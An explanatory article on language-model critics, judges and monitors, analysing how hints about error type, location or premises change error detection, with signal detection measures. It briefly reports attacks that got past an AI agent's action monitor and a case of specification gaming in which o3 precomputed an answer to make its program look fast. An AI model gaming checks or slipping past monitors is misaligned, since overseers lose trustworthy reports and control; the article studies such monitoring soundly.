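# Language model critics and the errors they are not told to look for

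## What critics do and what counts as a hint

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now check a good deal of work as well as produce it. A critic is a language model asked to find faults in a piece of work, such as a computer program, a proof, an essay or a record of what another AI system did. In the simplest arrangement, the critic receives a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a passage it quotes from the answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used this arrangement at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.

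Critics are routinely used to review code. Programmers submit changes to shared code as "pull requests", and a colleague usually reads each one before it is added. Coding systems now write more code than colleagues can read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a critic reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and that by October 2025 the same system was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

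A critic that outputs a score or a verdict is called a judge. The judges in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, mark one student's solution at a time, using a marking scheme (a "rubric") and a reference answer. Other judges read two answers and pick the better one, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes from direct scoring. Developers use judges' verdicts to compare models and to train them by rewarding good answers.

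A monitor is a critic that checks an AI system's outputs or actions for misbehaviour. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on its user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each action before it runs and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart, a separate agent that approves or denies the coding agent's proposed actions. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers commonly treat monitors as a kind of judge, since a monitor usually outputs a yes or a no.

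In all these uses, somebody has to write the critic's instructions, called its prompt, and a prompt can name only failures that someone has already thought of. Prompts do improve with experience. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared attacks that had got past Anthropic's monitor, Anthropic gave the monitor more information about the environment it protects and rules on where sensitive data may go. But somebody had to find those attacks first. If a critic catches mainly what its prompt names, it will be weakest on the errors its operator has not foreseen. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) call this a circularity in *Critical or Compliant?*, because those are the errors that most need catching.

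### Finding an error, and counting the finds

Suppose a tank holds 240 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute, and the problem is to find how many hours it takes to empty. The solution reads "240 / 8 = 30, so 30 hours". The division is right, but it gives minutes, so the correct answer is half an hour.

A critic can do four different things with this solution, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, define each as a task of its own:

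- detect that the solution contains an error at all;
- locate the first wrong step, which here is the move from 30 to "30 hours";
- classify the error by choosing from a fixed set of types;
- correct it, and arrive at half an hour.

A critic can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. A critic that rejects the solution because "240 / 8 is 32" has detected an error in the sense that its verdict is right, but it has not found the actual error. To guard against this, McAleese and colleagues ask human raters whether a critique includes a particular bug described beforehand. They ask separately whether the critique missed any serious problem, and whether it invented problems or focused on trivial ones.

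Classification is also difficult because the right answer depends on which set of error types is used. The nine types of Li and colleagues include both "unit conversion error" and "missing step", and the error in the tank problem could be either. One of their methods for creating a missing step is to delete the last line of a correct solution, so that the previous result becomes the answer. Deleting "30 / 60 = 0.5" from a correct solution to the tank problem leaves 30 as the answer. A critic that answers "missing step" when the label is "unit conversion error" therefore scores zero, even though its answer also describes the error correctly.

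Studies of critics measure more than these four things. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests feedback on a single answer, comparison of two answers, correction, and "meta-feedback", in which a model assesses another model's critique. A claim that a hint "improves accuracy" is therefore unclear unless it names the task.

For detection the basic measures are simple. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of flawed items that the critic flags, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are flawed. Write TP for flawed items that the critic flags, FN for flawed items that it passes, FP for sound items that it flags and TN for sound items that it passes. Then:

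- hit rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)
- false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

If a critic reviews 100 solutions, 20 of them flawed, and flags 15 of the flawed ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones, its hit rate is 75%, its miss rate 25% and its false alarm rate 10%. Its precision is 15 out of 23, about 65%. If the same critic reviews 2,000 solutions, again with 20 flawed, then at the same rates it still catches 15, but it also flags 198 sound solutions, and its precision falls to about 7%. The critic is no worse than before, but flawed solutions are rarer, so most of those it flags for a reviewer are sound.

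The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how a critic is used. For code review, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI value each comment as the chance that it is correct times the benefit if it is, minus the effort of having a person verify it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. Programmers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so the team gave up some recall for precision. They prefer recall over precision for the automated checks that grade a model's code during training, because a missed mistake does more harm there than a needless objection.

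This trade-off can't be measured on test sets that contain no sound items. All 1,800 solutions that Li and colleagues built contain an error, so detection accuracy equals the hit rate, and a critic that objected to everything would score 100%. A hint may raise the hit rate because the critic gets better at telling flawed work from sound work (its sensitivity) or because it needs less evidence to object (its threshold). Separating these two effects requires also testing the critic on sound items.

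### The kinds of hint

A hint is anything in the critic's prompt that narrows down what the error may be or where it may be. The table gives eight prompts for the tank, starting with one that has no hint.

| Hint | What the prompt adds for the tank | What the writer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Is this solution correct?" | Nothing |
| An error exists | "There is an error in this solution." | That this solution is wrong |
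| List of possible types | "Look for calculation errors, unit conversion errors and missing steps." | Which errors tend to occur |
| True type | "This solution contains a unit conversion error." | What went wrong in this solution |
| Location | "Check the step from 30 to 30 hours." | Where this solution goes wrong |
| Criterion | "The answer must be in the unit that the question asks for." | What a good answer requires |
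| Worked example | "A printer makes 2 pages a minute. A student says that 60 pages take 30 hours. This is wrong: they take 30 minutes." | One earlier case of the fault |
| Reference answer | "The correct answer is 0.5 hours." | How to solve the problem |

Three of these are true hints, meaning they depend on knowledge of the actual error in the solution under review: that it exists, its type and its location. An operator can write the others before any solution arrives, though each has its own drawback.

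A person needs to know very little to give the hint "There is an error". A programmer whose code fails a test, for example, knows that something is wrong but may not know what. In one of their prompts, Li and colleagues warn only that there *might* be errors, which anyone can say about anything without knowing whether it contains one.

A list of error types requires a catalogue of past errors, and its coverage depends on what that catalogue contains. Park and colleagues, who study written reasoning about moral situations, define three types for their judge: omissions, contradictions and hallucinations (invented details). The tank slip would fit under omissions, because the conversion to hours is missing. The prompt in *From Proof to Program* (2025) lists faulty logic, unproven assumptions, a wrong overall strategy, and mistakes in algebra or arithmetic, but not unit errors. A critic using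 that list might interpret "logic" broadly enough to include the tank slip. It might equally choose the remaining option, "None of the above", which the prompt defines as the absence of errors from the listed categories. Someone skimming the output could easily take that to mean there are no errors at all.

The same instruction can be a true hint in one setting and a guess in another. "Check for a unit conversion error" is a true hint if the writer has seen that error in the tank solution. If an operator puts the sentence before every solution, it is a one-item checklist, right for some solutions and misleading for others. Park and colleagues use a prompt of this second kind, which tells the judge to look for a missing premise whether or not the item lacks one.

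True hints come mostly from the experimenters, who put the errors there themselves. Li and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions according to a rule for each error type. Park and colleagues took sound chains of reasoning and removed a sentence, reversed one or inserted an unsupported detail. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code and explain each one in writing as if they had caught it in review. Planting errors gives researchers a dependable answer key, but results obtained with true hints come from a critic given information that the operator of a deployed critic normally doesn't have.

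Some criteria are much more specific than others. A rubric of the kind in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* lists qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy, relevance and clarity, which barely narrow the search for errors. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the now common practice of giving a judge separate yes-or-no criteria, which may differ from one item to the next. A teacher who sees that the tank question gives a rate per minute but asks for hours can write the criterion about units before any student has answered. That criterion comes close to naming the error, but writing it required only foresight about this question, not knowledge of this solution.

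Worked examples also require someone to have met or imagined the error beforehand. Li and colleagues include prompts with one example for each error type, so the critic gets an example of a unit error as well as its name.

Unlike the other hints, a reference answer names no kind of fault. Someone can supply "0.5 hours" by solving the problem, without knowing how a student might get it wrong. Comparing answers exposes any error that changes the final answer, whether it is a unit slip, a misread number or a mistake nobody has made before. If two errors cancel out, the answers match and the faulty reasoning goes undetected. The larger limitation is that someone has to have the answer. Lan and colleagues could give GPT-4 the correct answers to mathematics and programming problems when it drafted model critiques for their test. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026)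 compares judging with a reference and judging with a reference plus a rubric, but leaves one of its datasets out of both because no suitable reference answers exist for it. There is also no reference answer for an agent's work on a task that no one has done before.

### Three meanings of "not told"

People mean different things when they say that a critic was "not told" about a failure, and the differences affect what an experiment can show.

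The failure may simply be unnamed in the prompt, even if everyone concerned knows about it. A longer prompt could then include it. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, sorted the mistakes that models make in mathematics into 21 classes, then wrote a prompt that concentrates on eight of them. Their prompt is for solving problems rather than criticising solutions, but the other thirteen classes show how an error can be known, defined and still left out.

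The failure may instead be absent from the critic's training. This is hard to establish for a general-purpose language model, because its training text is vast and seldom open to inspection. It is easier to establish for a monitor that researchers have trained further on their own collection of examples. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 153,581 examples, in some runs on a single category of misbehaviour, to test whether training on known, easily produced misbehaviour helps a monitor detect subtler kinds that the training had not covered. These subtler kinds were "unseen" only in the sense that the collection left them out. The model had already read a great deal of other text, and the researchers knew exactly what the unseen cases were because they had assembled them.

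An unanticipated failure is one that nobody involved had thought of when the monitor was built. The most likely source is what Yang and colleagues call specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in a task or its scoring to appear successful without doing what its user wanted. They consider these loopholes difficult to predict. In one case they describe, OpenAI's o3 computed an answer in advance and stored it so that its program would look very fast. Now that this trick has been reported, any monitor's prompt can include it.

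The unit mistake in the tank example is a familiar kind of error that the four-type list in *From Proof to Program* doesn't name. Such mistakes are surely plentiful in the text that models learn from, and every mathematics teacher expects them. An experiment on them can show how much a critic depends on its instructions, but it gives only indirect evidence about failures that no one has imagined. Those are hard to test because whoever writes and labels a test case has already thought of the failure. Researchers can instead leave a known type of failure out of a monitor's training or instructions and use this held-out failure type as a stand-in for unknown ones.

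## How much detection improves when the critic is told the error type

The simplest way to measure a type hint is to show a critic the same flawed work with and without the error type named, as Li and colleagues did with their 1,800 planted errors in mathematics. They report that naming the type improved average accuracy by 45.9% at finding the wrong step and by 47.9% at correcting the solution. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% improvement. The weaker models account for most of the rise. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, found the wrong step in 84.3% of the grade-school problems without the hint and in 87.8% with it.

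### One true type per solution

Half of the solutions answer grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The other half answer harder questions from MathQA, at the level of a graduate admissions test. Each half contains 100 solutions for each of nine error types. Every solution has one wrong step, and later steps carry the wrong result forward. Human checkers reviewed 180 of the solutions and found that 92.5% followed the rules for the intended error, so a small share of the error labels may be wrong.

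The plain prompt asked whether the solution was correct and, if it wasn't, which step went wrong first. The hinted prompt added a paragraph stating that "the certain error type that appears in the [Solution] is calculation error", or whichever type applied, followed by a definition. This told the critic both that the solution contained an error and which of the nine types it was. Li and colleagues had no version of these two tasks that revealed only that an error existed, so their results can't show how much of any improvement came from knowing the type.

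The hinted prompt still let critics answer that the solution was correct, and they sometimes did. Of the 100 GSM8K solutions with calculation errors, GPT-4 judged 34 correct without a hint and 30 correct when the prompt stated that they contained a calculation error.

These are the shares of solutions in which each model found the first wrong step, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | GSM8K, no type | GSM8K, type given | MathQA, no type | MathQA, type given |
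|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 87.8% | 71.4% | 73.9% |
| GLM-4 | 64.0% | 74.4% | 55.1% | 60.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 35.9% | 56.7% | 23.9% | 39.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 18.4% | 20.9% | 17.6% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.7% | 29.4% | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The mean of the six models rises from 36.3% to 44.9% on GSM8K and from 31.0% to 36.4% on MathQA. These are relative gains of 24% and 17%, well short of the headline figure. The largest gain that Li and colleagues quote for this task is a factor of 12.71. That matches Gemini Pro's 39.4% on MathQA with the error type and no worked examples, divided by its 3.1% with worked examples and no error type. Worked examples hurt Gemini Pro badly on their own, and removing them accounts for much of the apparent gain.

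### Correcting the solution

The hint had a larger effect on correction, mostly because of one model. On GSM8K, the mean across the six models rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, and Gemini Pro's increase from 11.7% to 84.4% accounted for nearly three quarters of that rise. GPT-4 went from 90.1% to 92.2%.

For the four commercial models, the main results label the correction scores "zero-shot" (no worked examples), but the detailed results assign the same scores to prompts with worked examples. GPT-3.5, for example, has 16.9% on GSM8K in one and 29.6% in the other. The figures here come from the detailed results, which are more reliable because their scores for individual error types average out to the totals beside them. Gemini Pro's gain would be very large under either labelling.

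The detailed results also record how often each model said that a solution was wrong, whether or not it then fixed it. Dividing one by the other gives the share of flagged solutions that the model went on to correct. For MathQA:

| Model | Flagged, no type → type given | Corrected, no type → type given | Corrected as a share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38% → 85% | 27% → 40% | 72% → 48% |
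| Gemini Pro | 11% → 92% | 8% → 68% | 76% → 74% |
| GLM-4 | 92% → 95% | 69% → 69% | 76% → 73% |
| GPT-4 | 95% → 96% | 83% → 85% | 88% → 89% |

Gemini Pro corrected about three quarters of the solutions it flagged, with or without the hint, but it flagged many more with it. On calculation errors, it flagged 1 solution in 100 without the hint and 89 in 100 with it. GPT-3.5 also flagged far more solutions with the hint but corrected a smaller share of them, as would be expected if the hint led it to flag solutions whose errors it couldn't identify. Simply telling the models that an error was present, without naming its type, might have produced much of the increase in flagging. The experiment didn't penalize flagging too readily, since Li and colleagues used correct solutions only in a separate test of three prompt wordings.

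Naming the error type helped more with some kinds of error than others. When the prompt stated that a MathQA solution lacked a step, GPT-4's corrections fell from 81 in 100 to 74, GPT-3.5's from 25 to 20 and GLM-4's from 58 to 56. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but knowing that a step is missing gives a critic little help in working out what the step should be. A critic can find a calculation error by redoing the arithmetic, and all three models improved on calculation errors when told the type.

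Li and colleagues' classification prompt allows a rougher comparison, because it defined all nine error types without stating that any was present. With this list, GPT-3.5 flagged 73.7% of the GSM8K solutions, against 59.8% when asked to find the wrong step. GPT-4's rate rose only from 94.6% to 95.1%. Gemini Pro's rate fell from 54.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K but rose from 38.9% to 60.3% on MathQA. The two prompts also set different tasks, so these differences aren't purely the effect of naming types, but they do suggest that weaker models respond erratically to how a question is asked.

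### Separating "it is wrong" from "this is what is wrong"

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, come closer to separating the two pieces of information. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, including software problems, mathematics and logic puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash then made four damaged versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by swapping a cause with its effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number with a wrong one, or reversing a logical condition. In a hand-checked sample of 64 damaged answers, 92.2% were clearly wrong.

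For each flawed answer, the same model wrote three messages in the style of an impatient user. One gave the fix ("Other way around, X causes Y."), one said what was wrong without fixing it ("I think you mixed up cause and effect."), and one only rejected the answer ("Nope."). A model called the improver then revised the answer with one of these messages or none. The prompt without feedback asked the improver to look for gaps and inaccuracies but didn't state that the answer contained an error.

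The outcome measure is whether the revision "addresses the feedback", which Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by comparing the flawed answer with the revised one. The judge always saw the message containing the fix, even when the improver had seen a vaguer message or none. The outcome therefore measures repair, so an improver that noticed the error but fixed it wrongly would fail, and one that happened to rewrite the faulty passage correctly would pass. Human annotators agreed well with the judge (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

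Without feedback, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the answers. It repaired 89.7% when told only that the answer was wrong, 92.8% when told what was wrong, and 95.6% when given the fix. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 49.2% to 59.5%, 65.9% and 80.8%. (The running text of the paper gives Qwen3-8B 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix, but its tables agree on the higher figures.)

Telling the model only that an error existed produced a good part of the benefit. It added 3.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, and saying what was wrong added another 3.1. For Qwen3-8B, the two steps added 10.3 and 6.4 points. The split is approximate because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the two vaguer messages on only 100 answers per kind of error. A separate breakdown for Gemini 3 Flash starts from a lower rate without feedback, 81.7%, and gives 84.9% for "you are wrong" and 90.9% for the description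 of the error. In this breakdown, the description added about twice as much as "you are wrong" did.

The breakdown also suggests that a description matters most when cause and effect were swapped. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 84.8% of these answers without feedback, 79.6% after a bare rejection and 91.1% when told that the relation was backwards. After a bare rejection, an improver may change the wrong part of the answer. With about 100 answers in each group, the five-point drop could be chance, but the gap of more than eleven points between the two kinds of feedback is less likely to be.

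Some of these descriptions hint at the error's location rather than its type. "I think you mixed up cause and effect" gives the type, but "Check your if statement", the sample message for a reversed condition, gives the location, as does "Are you sure about X?" for a swapped name. The benefit of the middle message therefore combines the effects of both kinds of hint.

Users' complaints also raised the repair rate in 1,000 cases from actual conversations, from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. These figures deserve less weight because the human annotators agreed with the judge only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.24), and a user's message often doesn't contain the right answer.

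Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took 205 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the answer with feedback but failed without it, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which version was better, this time without telling it about the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the repaired version in only 54.6% of these cases, compared with 80.8% of the 574 corresponding cases for the smaller Qwen3-8B. A critic somewhat stronger than the model it checks may therefore still overlook many of the errors that the model could fix only with feedback.

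### Telling a model to look at the premises

Other tests plant the fault in the question itself. A sound answer has to point out that the question makes no sense, and a model asked only to solve the problem may not consider this. The instruction in these tests usually directs the model to the premises without specifying the kind of fault.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, built 1,200 flawed mathematics problems for a test called PCBench. In one problem, 10% of a library's books are in German, but a later sentence gives the share as 20%. Other problems contain a wrong conclusion drawn from the given facts, or a partial solution with a mistake that the model is asked to continue. A final group follows a faulty solution with a question about something else. Each flawed problem appears once on its own and once with an instruction to check the premises for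 errors. A response succeeds if it identifies and explains the flaw.

Across 15 models, the average success rate was 26% without an instruction to check and 66% with it. GPT-4o went from 11.0% to 57.4%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 36.2% to 69.8% and o4-mini from 4.0% to 74.2%. The range of scores across models also narrowed, from 4–41% without the instruction to 54–78% with it.

These gains are much larger than those GPT-4 made from a true error type, but they come from switching a model from solving a problem to reviewing it. A critic is already reviewing, so it has less to gain. Some of the models may also have detected the flaw without reporting it. On the easy problems, o4-mini's answers were on average 2.4 times as long when the premises were flawed as when they were sound, even though it reported only 4% of the flaws in the whole test. PCBench includes the sound originals of its problems,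 but it uses them to compare answer lengths, and none of its four measures is a false alarm rate.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that a model can't detect an error just because it doesn't mention it. The paper adds an unsupported premise to grade-school problems. Some of these premises supply the missing number, and others are no use for the calculation. In one example, the same model says that the problem gives no financial information when the premise is useless, but calculates an answer of $42 when the premise fills the gap. Nobody had told the model to reject premises, and going along with what a questioner assumes is ordinary cooperative behaviour. The result shows what the model checks by default, but not what it could check if asked.

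*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tests models on both flawed and sound questions, using either a standard prompt to answer the question or one that adds an instruction to briefly point out any false assumption. With the added instruction, the share of false assumptions that a Llama model openly contested rose from 0% to 74%. But the model also contested 57% of the sound questions, in one case by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. At these rates, if half the questions were flawed, only about 56% of its objections would fall on flawed questions. Only 53% of its explicit objections to false assumptions gave a correction that matched the reference. A success rate like PCBench's, which requires the model to explain the actual flaw, would exclude mistaken objections to flawed questions but would not account for objections to sound ones.

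"Check the premises" is also a broad request. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on requests for recommendations, distinguishes premises that are left out, that conflict with one another, or that rely on information the system doesn't have. To write the general instruction, an operator has to foresee that the question may be faulty, but not which kind of fault it will have.

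### When the critic already knows where to look

Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, tested the opposite extreme, in which the critic does not have to find the error. Kim marked the relevant words in Chinese-to-English translations and asked GPT-4o to name the kind of error. The basic prompt listed the categories, and GPT-4o chose the right one for 28.2% of 1,000 passages spread evenly over ten of them. Adding a definition of each category raised this to 28.5%, and adding both definitions and examples raised it to 30.3%. The model labelled about 43% of the passages as mistranslations, although only a tenth of them were.

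Describing the error types more fully therefore did little for a critic that already had the list and the location. The comparison doesn't show how naming the true category would have affected detection. The options in a prompt can also rule out a correct verdict. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o recognised none of the error-free translations, and Kim suspects this is because the prompt didn't offer "no error" as a severity level. With prompts that replaced the severity levels with a graded scoring guide, it recognised 10% to 12% of them.

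The table shows the main comparisons. The "before" and "after" values use each task's own measure, so only rows for the same task are directly comparable.

| Task | Hint | Model | Before | After | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the wrong step (GSM8K) | True type | GPT-3.5 | 14.7% | 29.4% | No sound items |
| Find the wrong step (GSM8K) | True type | GPT-4 | 84.3% | 87.8% | No sound items |
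| Correct the solution (MathQA) | True type | Gemini Pro | 8.2% | 68.0% | No sound items |
| Correct the solution (MathQA) | True type | GPT-4 | 83.4% | 84.7% | No sound items |
| Repair a damaged answer | "You are wrong" | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | No sound items |
| Repair a damaged answer | "You are wrong" | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | No sound items |
| Repair a damaged answer | What is wrong | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 65.9% | No sound items |
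| Repair a damaged answer | What is wrong | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 92.8% | No sound items |
| Report a flawed premise | "Check the premises" | GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | Not measured |
| Report a flawed premise | "Check the premises" | o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | Not measured |
| Contest a false assumption | "Point out any false assumption" | Llama | 0% | 74% | 57% with the hint |
| Name a marked translation error | Definitions of the types | GPT-4o | 28.2% | 28.5% | Recognised no sound translation |

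### Whether stronger models gain less

Strong models usually gain fewer percentage points on tasks they already do well. When told the error type, GPT-4 gained 3.5 points at finding the wrong step on GSM8K, compared with 14.7 for GPT-3.5 and 20.8 for Gemini Pro. But the weakest models also gained little, with LLaMA-2-7B improving by 2.5 points and LLaMA-2-13B not at all. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that naming an error gives too little guidance to a model that has trouble working out the error's cause. Their prompt turns common errors into questions, such as whether the conditions for using a theorem have been verified, and it improved results in three model families. Naming the error type seems to help most when a model often fails to check for an error that it could find.

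Percentage points also understate what a strong critic gains, because it has fewer failures left to remove. GPT-4 failed to find the wrong step in 15.7% of the GSM8K solutions without the hint and in 12.2% with it, so the hint removed about 22% of its failures. The hint removed 17% of GPT-3.5's failures, 29% of GLM-4's and 32% of Gemini Pro's. On MathQA, it removed 9% of the failures for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, 12% for GLM-4 and 20% for Gemini Pro. The hint therefore removed at least as large a share of GPT-4's failures as of GPT-3.5's, even though GPT-4 gained far fewer points.

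The repair experiment gave similar results. Telling the models what was wrong removed about 47% of Gemini 3 Flash's failures and 33% of Qwen3-8B's. The remaining failures are what matter to someone who relies on a critic, and by this measure Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, depended on the hint at least as much as Qwen3-8B.

Even the gain in points need not shrink for stronger models when a task leaves them plenty of room to improve. On PCBench, telling Qwen3 to check the premises added 39 points for the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 37 for the 30-billion version and 45 for the 235-billion version. The versions that reason at length before answering gained 30, 28 and 35 points. The larger models were better at checking premises when told to, but did so hardly more often without the instruction.

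The evidence is thinnest for the case that matters most here, in which a current model acts as the critic and the true error type is the only extra information it gets. Li and colleagues ran the one experiment that gives the true type for each item, but their models date from 2023 and early 2024. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used newer models and separated knowing that an error exists from having it described, but they measured repair rather than detection, and they didn't test how often a model trying to improve a correct answer damages it. Park and colleagues tested six more recent critics, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on flawed reasoning about images. All six had the most trouble detecting omissions, and their success still depended on how the question was asked.

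## Whether a hint improves judgement or only makes the critic object more

In Li and colleagues' experiment with true error types, every solution was wrong, so the gains could mean that the critic got better at telling wrong solutions from correct ones, or only that it objected more readily. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception since the 1960s, can separate these two explanations when a test also includes correct solutions.

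### Sensitivity and threshold

In signal detection theory, a critic gathers evidence that a solution is wrong and objects when the amount of evidence passes a threshold. Sound solutions produce some evidence too, since an unusual method can look like a mistake. Under the theory's assumptions, the amounts for sound solutions follow a normal distribution, and the amounts for flawed solutions follow another with the same standard deviation but a higher mean. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations.

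Nobody can observe these curves directly, but the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F show where the threshold falls on each. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a share into a position on the curve: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28. If a critic flags 10% of sound solutions, its threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the sound curve. If it flags 50% of flawed solutions, the same threshold lies exactly at the centre of the flawed curve. The two centres are therefore 1.28 apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the general formulas:

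- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The second quantity, c, is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two curves. At c = 0, the critic's miss rate equals its false alarm rate. The critic is reluctant to object when c is positive and objects readily when c is negative.

The table compares a critic's results without a hint and with each of two hypothetical hints, both of which raise its hit rate to 80%. The last two columns assume a batch of 100 solutions, 20 of them flawed.

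| Critic | H | F | d′ | c | Objections, right and wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 10 and 8 | 56% |
| First hint | 80% | 33% | 1.28 | −0.20 | 16 and 26 | 38% |
| Second hint | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 16 and 8 | 67% |

Suppose two hints each raise the share of flawed solutions that a critic objects to from 50% to 80%. The first has the same effect as telling the critic to be stricter, so it also objects to more sound solutions. The second makes the critic better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. Researchers who test only flawed solutions can't distinguish these effects, because both hints produce the same rise.

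The second hint lowers c even though the critic flags no more sound work than before, because the flawed curve has moved up and the midpoint has moved up with it. A lower c alone therefore doesn't show that a critic has become stricter, and the false alarm rate needs checking too.

Accuracy can also mislead. On equal numbers of flawed and sound solutions, the first hint raises accuracy from 70% to 73.5%, because the critic objected too rarely without it. That gain may be worth having, but an operator who knew nothing about the errors could get it by asking for more objections.

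A critic can have a high hit rate and still have a low d′. The Llama model in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* has a hit rate of 74% but a false alarm rate of 57%, so its d′ is only about 0.47. Some studies cannot detect this problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) tells each model that a Python function "contains a bug", and every function does, so the false alarm rate cannot be measured.

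### A general warning

Li and colleagues included sound solutions only in a separate test of three wordings of the request. For each of their nine error types, they used 50 flawed solutions and 50 sound ones. The first wording asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for an explanation. The third asked for both, but told the critic to act as a teacher marking the homework of a student "whose mathematical level is very poor" and warned that the work might contain many errors.

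Li and colleagues report the results as F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. F1 normally measures how well a critic finds flawed items, but these scores appear to measure how well it identifies sound ones. A critic that accepts everything would then have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 0.667. LLaMA-2-7B scored exactly 0.667 for every error type under the yes-or-no wording, and Li and colleagues note that the open models accepted almost everything with that wording.

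These are the F1 scores on the grade-school problems of GSM8K:

| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.672 | 0.875 | 0.805 |
| GLM-4 | 0.854 | 0.795 | 0.750 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.705 | 0.759 | 0.543 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.701 | 0.705 | 0.740 |

The warning lowered the score of every model in the table except Gemini Pro. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 had a 93% hit rate on their full set of flawed GSM8K solutions. If its hit rate was the same here without the warning, its F1 score implies that it rejected about 17% of sound solutions. With the warning, its F1 score implies that it rejected between 28% and 33%, provided that the warning didn't lower its hit rate.

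The weak open models went from accepting nearly every solution to rejecting nearly every one. On the harder MathQA problems, the warning lowered LLaMA-2-7B's F1 on sound solutions from 0.705 to 0.113, which is consistent with accepting only about 6% of them. A critic that accepts everything is as useless as one that rejects everything, and d′ is zero for both, but F1 on sound solutions is 0.667 for the first and 0 for the second.

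Gemini Pro was too lenient, catching only 22% of the errors in the full GSM8K set, so a push towards objecting brought it closer to a sensible balance. It could have improved without any gain in sensitivity, just as the first hint in the worked example raised accuracy without one. The rest of the prompt also matters, since asking GPT-4 for an explanation changed its F1 by 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the warning.

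### Reluctant critics and eager ones

Early tests found that strong models objected too rarely as critics. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a test with 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B that experts had checked for errors. None of the errors were planted. Among the 12 critics tested, stronger models had higher precision but lower recall.

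GPT-4 made errors in 62.9% of its responses to a task that asked whether a source text supported every part of a claim. As a critic of those responses, Llama 2 70B had a recall of 83.2% and a precision of 62.4%, while the January 2024 version of GPT-4 had a recall of 11.9% and a precision of 95.0%. These figures imply that Llama also flagged about 85% of the sound responses, so it couldn't tell them from the flawed ones, and its recall was high only because it objected to most responses. GPT-4 flagged about 1% of the sound responses, which gives it a d′ of roughly 1.1 and a very high threshold for objecting.

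GPT-4 could not have matched the human experts just by lowering its threshold. The experts caught 95.5% of the errors in a sample of the same task, and with a d′ of 1.1, GPT-4 would have had to reject about 72% of sound responses to catch that many. On average across the 12 models, recall was about 17% higher when they were asked to "detect errors" than when they were asked whether the response was valid, and listing the "error" option before "no error" also raised it. But these changes in wording hardly affected the strong models, and Kamoi and colleagues found no consistent effect on precision. Giving the critics written steps to follow didn't help either.

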